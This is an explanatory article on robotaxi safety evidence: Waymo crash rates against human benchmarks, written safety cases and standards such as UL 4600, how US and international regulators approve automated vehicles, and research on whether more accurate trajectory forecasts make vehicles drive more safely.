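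The records also need a lot of cleaning. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an unpublished journal submission from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate hitting a vehicle, which left 736.

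### Waymo compared with human drivers

Teoh and colleagues then compared Waymo with human drivers. People fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, while Waymo had to report even trivial contacts. The researchers therefore read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of Waymo's exposed sensors. They kept the doubtful cases, which makes the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

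That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The human benchmark was police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without a driver.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
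| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is too large to be due to chance. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are much less certain, with intervals that range from a large reduction to a clear increase.

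Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so given sampling error alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

Waymo's own figures cover more miles, about 220 million without a driver by March 2026. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than its human benchmark, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Even if the benchmark is accurate, sampling error with so few crashes leaves a range of about 82% to 99% for the true reduction. The trade site EVwire reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo earlier reported 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists,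 which is stronger evidence on these groups than four crashes can provide.

Figures for a single city can still be weak evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over its miles in Atlanta, and that its cars had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

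Insurance claims don't depend on crashes being reported to the police. A 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reductions were almost as large against recent cars with driver-assistance technology, at 86% and 90%. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

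Waymo's staff wrote or co-wrote much of this research, so the IIHS study matters as an outside check, though it still depends on Waymo's mileage figures. Its benchmark covers whole urban areas, and Waymo may have driven on slower streets than the average person there. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without miles broken down by speed limit, nobody can tell how much this affects the result.

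Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because 31 of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo vehicle with no one inside. This is a benefit if the empty trips replace trips by human drivers, but not if they add traffic.

The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people really drive, but caution that a crash rate below the benchmark doesn't make a vehicle "safe". A robotaxi could easily have a lower crash rate than the average driver and still perform worse than NIEON, the attentive driver model in Waymo's conflict tests.

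IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the results encouraging but says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly miles by location and to code injuries the way other crash databases do. These requests seem modest, and without these changes the public has to trust every company except Waymo.

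### From crash rates to forecasts

A low crash rate is good evidence that a vehicle drives safely, but much weaker evidence that it predicts people's behavior well. Robotaxis also avoid crashes because their sensors cover all directions, they keep their distance, and alcohol never impairs their driving.

Few crashes help show how well a vehicle predicts what other road users will do. In the IIHS study, Waymo's vehicle was stationary before 28 of the 64 crashes, and the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10. A bad prediction could have contributed to some of the others, for example if a robotaxi braked for a car it wrongly expected to pull out and was hit from behind. The reports companies submit rarely give enough detail to tell.

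Sorting crashes by type helps somewhat. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all companies with the mix for human drivers, and separates turns across another vehicle's path from other turns. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, but it can't show whether a company crashes more or less often overall. The paper also describes an earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles that found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. This is probably the best support for Waymo's predictions from crash counts, since drivers at intersections have to judge who will go first. But obeying signals and watching every approach at once would also reduce those crashes.

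Combining results from different software versions can hide a new fault. Suppose bad forecasts cause one crash every 25 million miles, and an update doubles that rate. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would expect about four such crashes in the next 12 weeks instead of two. But even without the fault, the fleet would have four or more about 14% of the time. The company could carry passengers with the worse software for three months and still not have clear evidence of the fault from crashes.

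Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes road data as a way to confirm predictions the company made before deployment, and rejects the idea that any single metric can establish safety. Waymo doesn't rely on crash counts to approve a release, which is sensible because crash data arrive only after the public has borne the risk.

Many misjudgements never appear in crash data because a pedestrian may jump back or an oncoming driver may brake. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) described software that could drive on past a school bus while the bus's stop signals were still active. Each time it did so without hitting anyone, it slightly lowered Waymo's crash rate by adding miles without a crash.

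## The case for a written safety argument that outsiders can check

Forecast scores, staged conflicts, behavioural limits and crash counts each miss faults that another method might catch, so safety-assurance specialists don't think any one method can justify a launch. They want a written argument that also states what the developer still doesn't know, and they want people who don't profit from the launch to check it for mistakes.

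Test results also need an argument for why they apply to real driving. Good calibration in Phoenix supports driverless service in Boston only if drivers in the two cities leave driveways in similar ways. A pass in simulation means little if the simulated drivers don't behave like real ones. Engineers rely on assumptions like these even when they don't write them down, but outsiders need to see them in writing to challenge them.

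### What goes into a safety case

Engineers call such a document a safety case. The best-known standard for autonomous vehicles is UL 4600, which the American standards company Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its own approach, quotes the standard's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Because the argument is limited to a given environment, Zoox, for example, could still argue after its Las Vegas crash that its vehicles were safe on slower streets.

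The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each can be supported with a test result, an analysis or an audit. UL 4600 lists topics that the developer must address, including prediction, but sets no pass marks and prescribes no particular tests. A developer following the standard must argue that its forecasts are good enough for the intended use, but chooses how to measure that.

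Favarò and colleagues trace written safety arguments to older industries, where engineers often wrote them only after a disaster. They cite the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where 167 people died in 1988. Britain afterwards required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation and get the regulator to accept it before they could operate. No American regulator has an equivalent power over driverless cars nationwide.

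Two international standards help engineers find the hazards that a safety case must cover. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor, while ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that works as designed but misjudges the situation. Most bad forecasts fall under ISO 21448 because they happen without a malfunction.

Favarò and colleagues combine these standards into a causal chain, which fits the Las Vegas crash well. The triggering condition was a car creeping out of a driveway towards a fast-moving robotaxi. The software's weakness was overconfidence, which led to the hazardous behaviour of steering to pass a car it expected to keep moving. The vehicles collided only because the other car stopped where it did and neither could avoid contact in time. An engineer can try to break the chain at any point, for example by making the robotaxi slow down near occupied driveways however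 confident its forecast is.

ISO 21448 also calls for developers to look for hazardous situations that nobody has yet thought of. Developers can never show that they have found every such situation, so they have to explain in the safety case why their search was good enough to end.

### A small example

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicle responds safely to cars leaving driveways on roads with limits up to 45 miles an hour. It might support this with four narrower claims:

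| Claim | Evidence before launch | Sign in service that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the other car early enough to respond | Detection distances at each speed, by day and night, with and without parked vans in the way | Too many cars first detected inside the stopping distance |
| The stated chance that the car will pull out is accurate | Calibration on recordings kept out of training, separated by city and speed | Cars given a 90% chance pull out much less often than that |
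| The vehicle's path is safe whether the car pulls out or waits | Staged and simulated conflicts with both outcomes | Gaps below a set minimum, even without contact |
| The tests include the ways in which local drivers leave driveways | The share of each new batch of road events that the scenario library lacks | That share rises after launch |

UL 4600 calls the measurements in the last column safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold tied to a claim, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false or in serious doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

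An indicator can work much faster than a crash count. Suppose the fleet meets 1,000 cars a week to which it gives a 90% chance of pulling out, and the developer sets an alarm to go off if 870 or fewer do. If the forecasts are calibrated and the encounters are independent, the weekly number averages 900, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 9.5$$

The alarm would then go off by chance less than once in ten years. If a software update made the forecasts overconfident and only 85% of these cars pulled out, the alarm would have about a 97% chance of going off in the first week.

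An outsider could challenge this safety case without seeing any source code. They could ask whether the calibration data included enough encounters above 40 miles an hour, where Zoox's fault occurred, and whether it included cars that the sensors detected late. The forecast for a car detected late is based on fewer observations, so the first two claims could both hold on average even if the vehicle performed badly whenever a parked van hid the driveway. An outsider could also ask whether the robotaxi's braking policy has changed since the developer recorded the encounters, because drivers may now respond to the vehicle differently.

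The developer may have good answers to all of these questions. A safety case is useful because it must include those answers before the launch, and because someone can later compare them with what happened.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo has described its approach in three main papers. The first, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, appeared in October 2020, when the company's cars had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver. Waymo judged its driving software on whether it avoided crashes, completed trips and obeyed traffic rules. It published no separate measure of how well the software predicted what other people would do.

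Waymo needs a model of other people's behaviour to simulate what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. It acknowledged "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how other drivers would have reacted, and more uncertainty about pedestrians and cyclists. If the simulated pedestrians and the vehicle's forecasts reflect the same mistaken belief about people, behaviour that is dangerous on the street could pass in simulation. A safety case would have to explain why the simulation and the forecasts are unlikely to share mistakes.

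The 2023 paper describes how Waymo writes its safety case. For each test method, Waymo claims that the pass mark is reasonable and that there is credible evidence the vehicle meets it. Waymo fills in a table with columns for the argument, its evidence, its limitations and the rejected alternatives.

The last two columns respond to a criticism by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Waymo also had people outside the testing teams write the safety case, and had another internal reviewer check for bias. These are sensible precautions, but a company's own reviewers still have reasons to want the launch to go ahead.

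Prediction has an indirect role in this framework. Waymo calls the road user who first does something surprising the "initiator" of a conflict, and the one who has to react the "responder". To decide whether the creeping car or the robotaxi was the initiator, an analyst must decide what each should have expected of the other. The answer affects which tests apply, because Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover only conflicts that someone else initiates. A robotaxi that swerves in response to a bad forecast may itself be the initiator, in which case those tests would not cover the conflict.

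Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". Readers can see the template that Waymo fills in and some of the research behind it, but not the completed safety case.

The third paper gives the standards that Waymo applies before it approves a release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria. Six concern only how the vehicle drives:

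- **Collision avoidance testing** compares the software with a reference driver such as NIEON.
- **Predicted collision risk** compares its estimated crash rate with a human benchmark, at each level of severity.
- **Impeded progress** covers vehicles that stop, slow down or get stranded where they shouldn't.
- **Rules of the road** covers compliance with traffic law.
- **Vulnerable road users** brings together the evidence on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
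- **High severity** examines situations that could cause serious injuries, including how often new ones turn up.

The others cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, testing written requirements, handling software bugs, managing known risks, and monitoring after launch.

Throughout these criteria, "predicted" refers to Waymo's estimate of how its own vehicle will perform. No criterion deals specifically with forecasts of what other people will do. A bad forecast could show up in, for example, a simulated collision, a near miss with a cyclist or a bug report. Waymo may also have written requirements for its predictor, which the third of the twelve criteria would cover, but it hasn't published any.

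Leaving prediction out of the criteria is defensible, because a separate pass mark for forecasts could lead engineers to improve a score that matters little for driving. But outsiders cannot tell from the criteria whether events forecast at 90% probability happen nine times in ten.

The high-severity criterion comes closest to solving the problem of incomplete scenario libraries. Waymo tracks the "rate of discovery" of new situations that could seriously injure people. Publishing that rate would help outsiders judge how many remain undiscovered, while revealing little about how the software works.

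Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one score. The person in charge of each method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides. The board can also approve a release for fewer miles or cities. No criterion automatically overrides the rest, though Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has sometimes blocked a deployment.

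Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up risks from such different sources into a reliable total. They are probably right, but this leaves the most important step to the judgement of the company's employees. The paper also leaves out the numerical targets. They say that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use, then agree on minimum benchmarks. In a post on the same work, Waymo says that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a vehicle is ready.

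According to Waymo (2025), an outside auditor, the German testing company TÜV SÜD, reviewed the policies behind its safety case and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. The auditor found that the programme met an industry guideline and the international standard ISO 15026-2. This is useful evidence that Waymo has a serious process and applies it. But the audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, so the public can't judge from it whether the vehicle's forecasts are accurate or whether Waymo's targets are strict enough.

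### Aurora and Gatik

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published more of the argument's outline. Aurora begins with the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and divides it into five:

- Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- Fail-safe: it remains so when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves safety problems that pose an unreasonable risk.
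- Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the organisation behind it deserves trust.

A truck that misjudges a merging car while all its equipment is working would fail under "proficient". Under "continuously improving", Aurora should notice if such misjudgements become more common, since one of its claims there is that it measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety.

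Aurora says its full framework has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, and that engineers adapt it to each type of vehicle. The company has made the top four levels public. Outsiders can therefore check whether Aurora has left out a topic, but not whether its claims are true, because the evidence stays inside the company. Waymo, by contrast, has published research on individual tests but little of the argument that connects them.

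Gatik, which runs automated delivery trucks on short fixed routes, took a third approach and announced that outside assessors would examine its safety case. A fixed route makes the job easier because assessors can visit every driveway and junction on it, which would be impossible with a robotaxi service covering a whole city. None of the three companies has published a complete safety case with its evidence.

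### What American regulators ask for

A company doesn't need federal approval before it sells or operates a new vehicle in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mostly assume a human driver and that NHTSA relies on its investigation and recall powers to evaluate automated vehicles.

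The federal brake standard has little to do with prediction. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to stop requiring brake controls in vehicles that no human will drive, but those vehicles would still have to stop within the required distance. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question, which the standard doesn't cover.

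Companies need an exemption if their vehicles can't meet the existing standards. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the vehicle would be at least as safe as a vehicle that met the standards. Zoox needed an exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and in July 2026 NHTSA allowed it to begin commercial service, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Waymo's cars still have steering wheels, so it didn't need an exemption. In September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab without one, according to a highly critical article by Bode (2026). A company can therefore face more federal review for removing a steering wheel than for installing a new prediction model.

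NHTSA's planned rules on how automated vehicles drive are at an early stage. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for automated vehicle "competency" (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Holland & Knight reported the next day that NHTSA was still developing the advance notice that would start the process. Such a notice usually asks for comments on a problem before the agency proposes any rule, so binding requirements are probably years away.

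In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary scheme that would have asked participants for an independent assessment of their safety processes. Covington reports that industry comments suggested few companies would have joined, while safety advocates thought a voluntary scheme wouldn't be enough.

Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to write one and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that the transport bill a House committee approved in the spring omits the Act but includes a similar requirement for automated trucks.

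California is stricter, requiring a company to prepare a safety case and get separate DMV permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer a commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. After the DMV approved a larger service area for Waymo in November 2025, the company had to ask the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* shows.

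### Approval rules elsewhere

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

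The global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after launch, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative said at a session in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach supports the view that no single test is enough.

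The American delegation supported the rules, but Covington points out that they have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own. That could be difficult because American law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, and two competent assessors can read the same safety case and disagree. A rule that depended on whether the argument was convincing might not survive a legal challenge. NHTSA presents its planned competency standards as the first in the world that could meet the objectivity requirement.

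| Rules | What happens before launch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An approval authority examines the safety case, the company's safety management and test results | Adopted in June 2026, but not yet in force by early December, because members have six months to object |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and safety management, and has the vehicle tested | In force since 2022, originally for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year |
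| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises the vehicle, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives | Law since May 2024, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China's national pilot and city rules | Ministries approve vehicles for the pilot, while cities license robotaxi services | Pilot open since November 2023; the first two cars that drive themselves with a human on standby gained approval in December 2025 |

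Britain's Act requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making autonomous vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Regulators therefore have to decide how quickly a careful person would realise that another driver won't give way, which is the same question Waymo's reference models are meant to answer.

None of these regimes appears to set a pass mark for prediction. An assessor can ask about forecasts when examining a safety case, and a test in which another car cuts in will expose some bad ones. But a company could apparently gain approval under any of them without stating how often its forecasts are right. UL 4600 calls for an argument about prediction, but it is voluntary in the United States.

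### Who should decide that the argument is good enough

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and the main author of the original UL 4600 draft, is among the best-known critics of self-certification. He objects that American companies can put driverless vehicles on public roads without following standards their own industry helped write. He and the law professor William Widen argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022) that this gives the public little reason to trust the companies' assurances.

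Koopman also objects to leaving the decision with the people who gain from a launch. A company short of money may accept a risk that a pedestrian, who is not consulted, would reject. In his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he adds that a good average safety record is not enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall while shifting some of the danger from passengers to cyclists, or while driving in ways that would count as negligent in a human. A safety case can address each of these possibilities, but only if someone requires the developer to include them.

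In 2021 Waymo proposed a form of self-certification to the US transport department, in which regulation would begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act takes a similar approach. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, criticised a draft of the act at a House hearing in January 2026. He objected that companies wouldn't have to submit their safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive. Brooks (2026) also wrote in his testimony that the draft would allow commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. If regulators see a safety case only on request, they will probably not request it until after a crash.

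Developers reply that full disclosure would give away trade secrets. Waymo said in 2020 that its test scenarios and metrics were proprietary. In 2022 it sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application from the public, including answers to the agency's safety questions, and a judge sided with the company. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed scenario library takes years to build and a rival could copy it. But that is mainly a reason not to publish the material, and a regulator or an assessor bound to confidentiality could still read all of it. Developers could also publish a table showing how often forecasts come true in each city without revealing how to build a better predictor.

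The other common objection, and a stronger one, is that the software changes too quickly for outside approval. When Zoox found its fault, it could restrict its vehicles within two days and then update them. If every update needed months of government review, passengers might have to ride in vehicles with known faults, or companies might avoid fixing small ones. A safety case approved in January could also describe software that the company has replaced by June.

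However, outsiders could review the overall argument, the tests each release must pass and the thresholds at which a claim would be proved wrong, without having to approve every release. The developer could then update the software freely within those terms, and report to the regulator when an indicator crossed its threshold. For the driveway claims, the developer would report the week in which only 850 of 1,000 cars pulled out as forecast. The UN rules require monitoring and reporting after launch, although they leave much of the detail to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

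Outside review can also fail. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A contractor had prepared its safety case, and an independent adviser had reviewed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the work was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Favarò and colleagues similarly write that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good automated driving system.

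The Nimrod reviewers had access to the safety case but too little reason to doubt it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives companies a reason to be candid by making it a crime, in some circumstances, to give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information from them. Reviewers' work would also be easier if the safety case included figures that could be checked against what happens on the road, such as how many of the cars predicted to pull out of driveways would do so.

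## Do more accurate forecasts make for safer driving?

Publishing how often forecasts come true would help outside reviewers only if vehicles with better forecasts also drive more safely. When researchers swapped one imperfect predictor for another, the vehicle often drove no better with the more accurate one, although a robotaxi that knew exactly where everyone would be should be able to avoid nearly all of them.

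The research is easy to misread because "trajectory prediction" can refer to two different tasks. Some studies score forecasts of other road users, while others score the path a vehicle plans for itself by its distance from the path a human driver took in the same recording. Both use the same displacement formulas, but the second kind of score doesn't measure how well a vehicle forecasts other road users. A vehicle can get a bad score for its own path just by choosing a different lane from the human.

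### Errors of the same size can have different consequences

Suppose a car in a driveway stops at the kerb. One forecast put it a metre into a robotaxi's lane, and another put it a metre back up the drive. Both forecasts are wrong by a metre, but only the first gives the robotaxi a reason to swerve.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed weighting each error by its effect on the vehicle's plan:

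$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} f_a\, e_a$$

Here $e_a$ is the ordinary error for road user *a*, and *A* is the set of road users in the scene. The weight $f_a$ depends on how much the cost of the vehicle's plan changes when *a*'s forecast position moves slightly. The cost function penalizes things like leaving the lane, harsh control and getting close to others. Ivanovic and Pavone fitted it to human driving so that the score wouldn't depend on any one company's planner.

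In one simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle's path had identical displacement errors, but one veered into the autonomous vehicle's path and the other veered away. The plan's sensitivity was 0.90 for the first forecast, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the other vehicle's true path. Each error was weighted by 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeded the true path's, so the first error counted 1.33 times and the second counted once.

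This version penalizes false alarms more than missed dangers. If the car pulls out when the forecast was that it would stay at the kerb, the sensitivity at the forecast position is low, so the error gets no extra weight even though it could cause a crash. Using the higher of the sensitivities at the forecast and actual positions would fix that. In 2025, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues wrote that there was still a need for scores that penalize hazardous errors more heavily than harmless ones.

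### What the planner does with the forecast

*Closing the Loop* compares the effects of the predictor and the planner. The researchers chose 50 recorded scenes in which the vehicle and another road user were due at the same spot within about three seconds. They simulated driving through these scenes with eight predictors, including an "oracle" that replayed what the other road users actually did and one that used only simple physics.

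The researchers also used two planners. The simpler one considers only the most probable path for each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several paths and delays choosing between its plans until it has to. The table gives collisions in 50 scenes and an overall driving score from 0 to 1 that also covers comfort and progress.

| Predictor | Average error of closest path | Simpler planner: collisions (score) | Contingency planner: collisions (score) |
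|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 6 (0.75) | 1 (0.88) |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 (0.65) | 3 (0.84) |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 (0.70) | 4 (0.82) |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 8 (0.70) | 1 (0.85) |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 7 (0.59) | 4 (0.79) |
| Simple physics | 1.5–2.9 m | 9 (0.70) | 2 (0.75) |

Across all eight predictors, switching to the contingency planner cut collisions from 55 to 19 in 400 runs. The choice of predictor mattered much less. With the simpler planner, crude physics-based prediction scored as well as the best neural networks, and even perfect forecasts led to six collisions. The contingency planner scored better overall with the neural networks than with physics-based prediction, but it did not have fewer collisions. Driving seems to have been better with MTR-Mini than with MTR, which has seven times as many parameters, but a difference of three collisions in 50 runs could easily be chance.

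AutoBot's forecasts changed more from one moment to the next than those of the other full-sized networks, which may explain its poor results with the simpler planner. A planner that follows a single path has to keep changing course when the most probable path keeps changing. A benchmark that scores one forecast per scene can't measure these changes.

### When the vehicle changes what others do

The traffic in those 50 scenes followed its recorded paths whatever the vehicle did. Real drivers react to what a robotaxi does, so if two predictors make it drive differently, the people around it will also behave differently.

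In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how forecast accuracy affects driving. They tested eight predictors, from constant speed to neural networks, in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. They ran each predictor with two planners, using 50 scenarios in each experiment, and rated the driving on safety, comfort and speed. Because one planner rarely hit anyone, they counted time spent within a metre of another road user as unsafe.

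Predictors' average error on recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner. The correlation became much stronger when the researchers measured each predictor's error during its own drives. They attribute much of the original mismatch to the difference between recorded traffic and traffic that reacts to the car: 77% under the simpler planner and 70% under the more sophisticated one.

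Those percentages measure how far the correlation moved towards a perfect −1. They imply that it went from about 0 to −0.77 with the simpler planner and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with the other. With only eight predictors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant, so only the −0.77 is. Cause and effect could also run in the other direction, since a vehicle that brakes erratically makes the drivers around it harder to predict.

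Running time mattered too. When the sophisticated planner had to work in real time, it got a driving score of 0.753 with the constant-speed predictor, which takes a millisecond, and 0.616 with HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds. When the time limit was 30 times longer, the two scores were almost level. Faster computers would reduce HiVT's handicap, but accuracy benchmarks don't show it because they don't measure running time.

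### Rewarding a spread of forecasts

If a planner can prepare for several possibilities, a predictor that lists more of them may be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate. Da and colleagues built this idea into a score called ED-Eva:

$$\text{score} = P_c\,D - (1-P_c)\,E$$

*E* is the average displacement error, *D* measures how widely the forecast paths spread, and $P_c$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical. Spread therefore gets more weight at a busy junction, while accuracy gets more on a quiet highway.

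Researchers tested three neural-network predictors with one planner in 9,059 recorded scenes. They calculated how well various scores matched the quality of driving from scene to scene. Because they did this separately for each predictor, the results don't show which predictor to choose, and three would be too few for that anyway.

The vehicle tended to drive better in scenes where the forecasts were worse. Displacement scores, with signs reversed so that higher meant more accurate, had correlations of −0.34 to −0.42 with the overall driving score. Speed probably explains much of this, because on a fast, open road forecasts miss by more metres while the vehicle scores highly for efficiency. The correlation between accuracy and the collision part of the driving score stayed between −0.12 and 0.12.

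ED-Eva did better, with correlations of +0.18 to +0.27, but even the highest accounts for only 7% of the variation in driving. The correlation for spread alone was inconsistent, at about −0.6 for two predictors and +0.6 for the third. A predictor can also raise *D* by spreading its paths into places no car would go. Da and colleagues suggest limiting the spread to distances a car could physically reach. Negative log-likelihood seems a more natural remedy because it penalizes probability assigned to the wrong places.

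### Studies of the vehicle's own path

The best-known evidence against open-loop scores concerns planned paths. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues tested planners in 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Both scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Closeness to the human's path | Driving in simulation |
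|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 |
| IDM, a car-following rule over 20 years old | 38 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which is PDM-Closed with later positions adjusted | 84 | 93 |

PDM-Open received no information about other road users, yet it imitated the human driver's path better than any other planner. In simulation, however, it drifted off the road as its small errors accumulated. In PDM-Hybrid, a neural network adjusted only the part of the path beyond the first two seconds, and the simulated car's controller never used that part. The adjustment doubled the imitation score but left the driving unchanged.

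Dauner and colleagues describe the relationship between the two scores as negative. Across the seven planners in their main comparison, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.5, which is weak evidence of a general trade-off. PDM-Closed forecast other road users' movement by assuming they would keep a constant speed, yet it drove better than every neural network in the comparison.

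In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) explain how such errors accumulate. They trained one version of a model on recordings and another partly on simulated drives that included the model's own mistakes and traffic that reacted to it. Although the title refers to trajectory prediction, the collision results concern the vehicle's own path.

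At a busy Frankfurt intersection, the two versions collided about equally often, in 1.43% and 1.31% of runs, when the vehicle followed its first six-second path to the end. When it replanned every second, which is the least often a real vehicle could replan, the rates were 10.13% and 2.08%. On nuScenes, a more ordinary dataset, replanning every second gave collision rates of 2.74% and 2.00%, although both versions stayed equally close to the human's path. The test traffic was recorded, so these results don't show how either version would cope with people who react to the vehicle.

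A better open-loop score might still predict driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM checks a four-second planned path against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive drives a simulated car along 220 short routes among traffic that reacts. NAVSIM's score is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

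where NC stands for avoiding collisions for which the vehicle is at fault, DAC for staying on the road, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress.

Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive's driving score. For plain distance from the human's path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. Neither −0.36 nor −0.14 differs significantly from zero.

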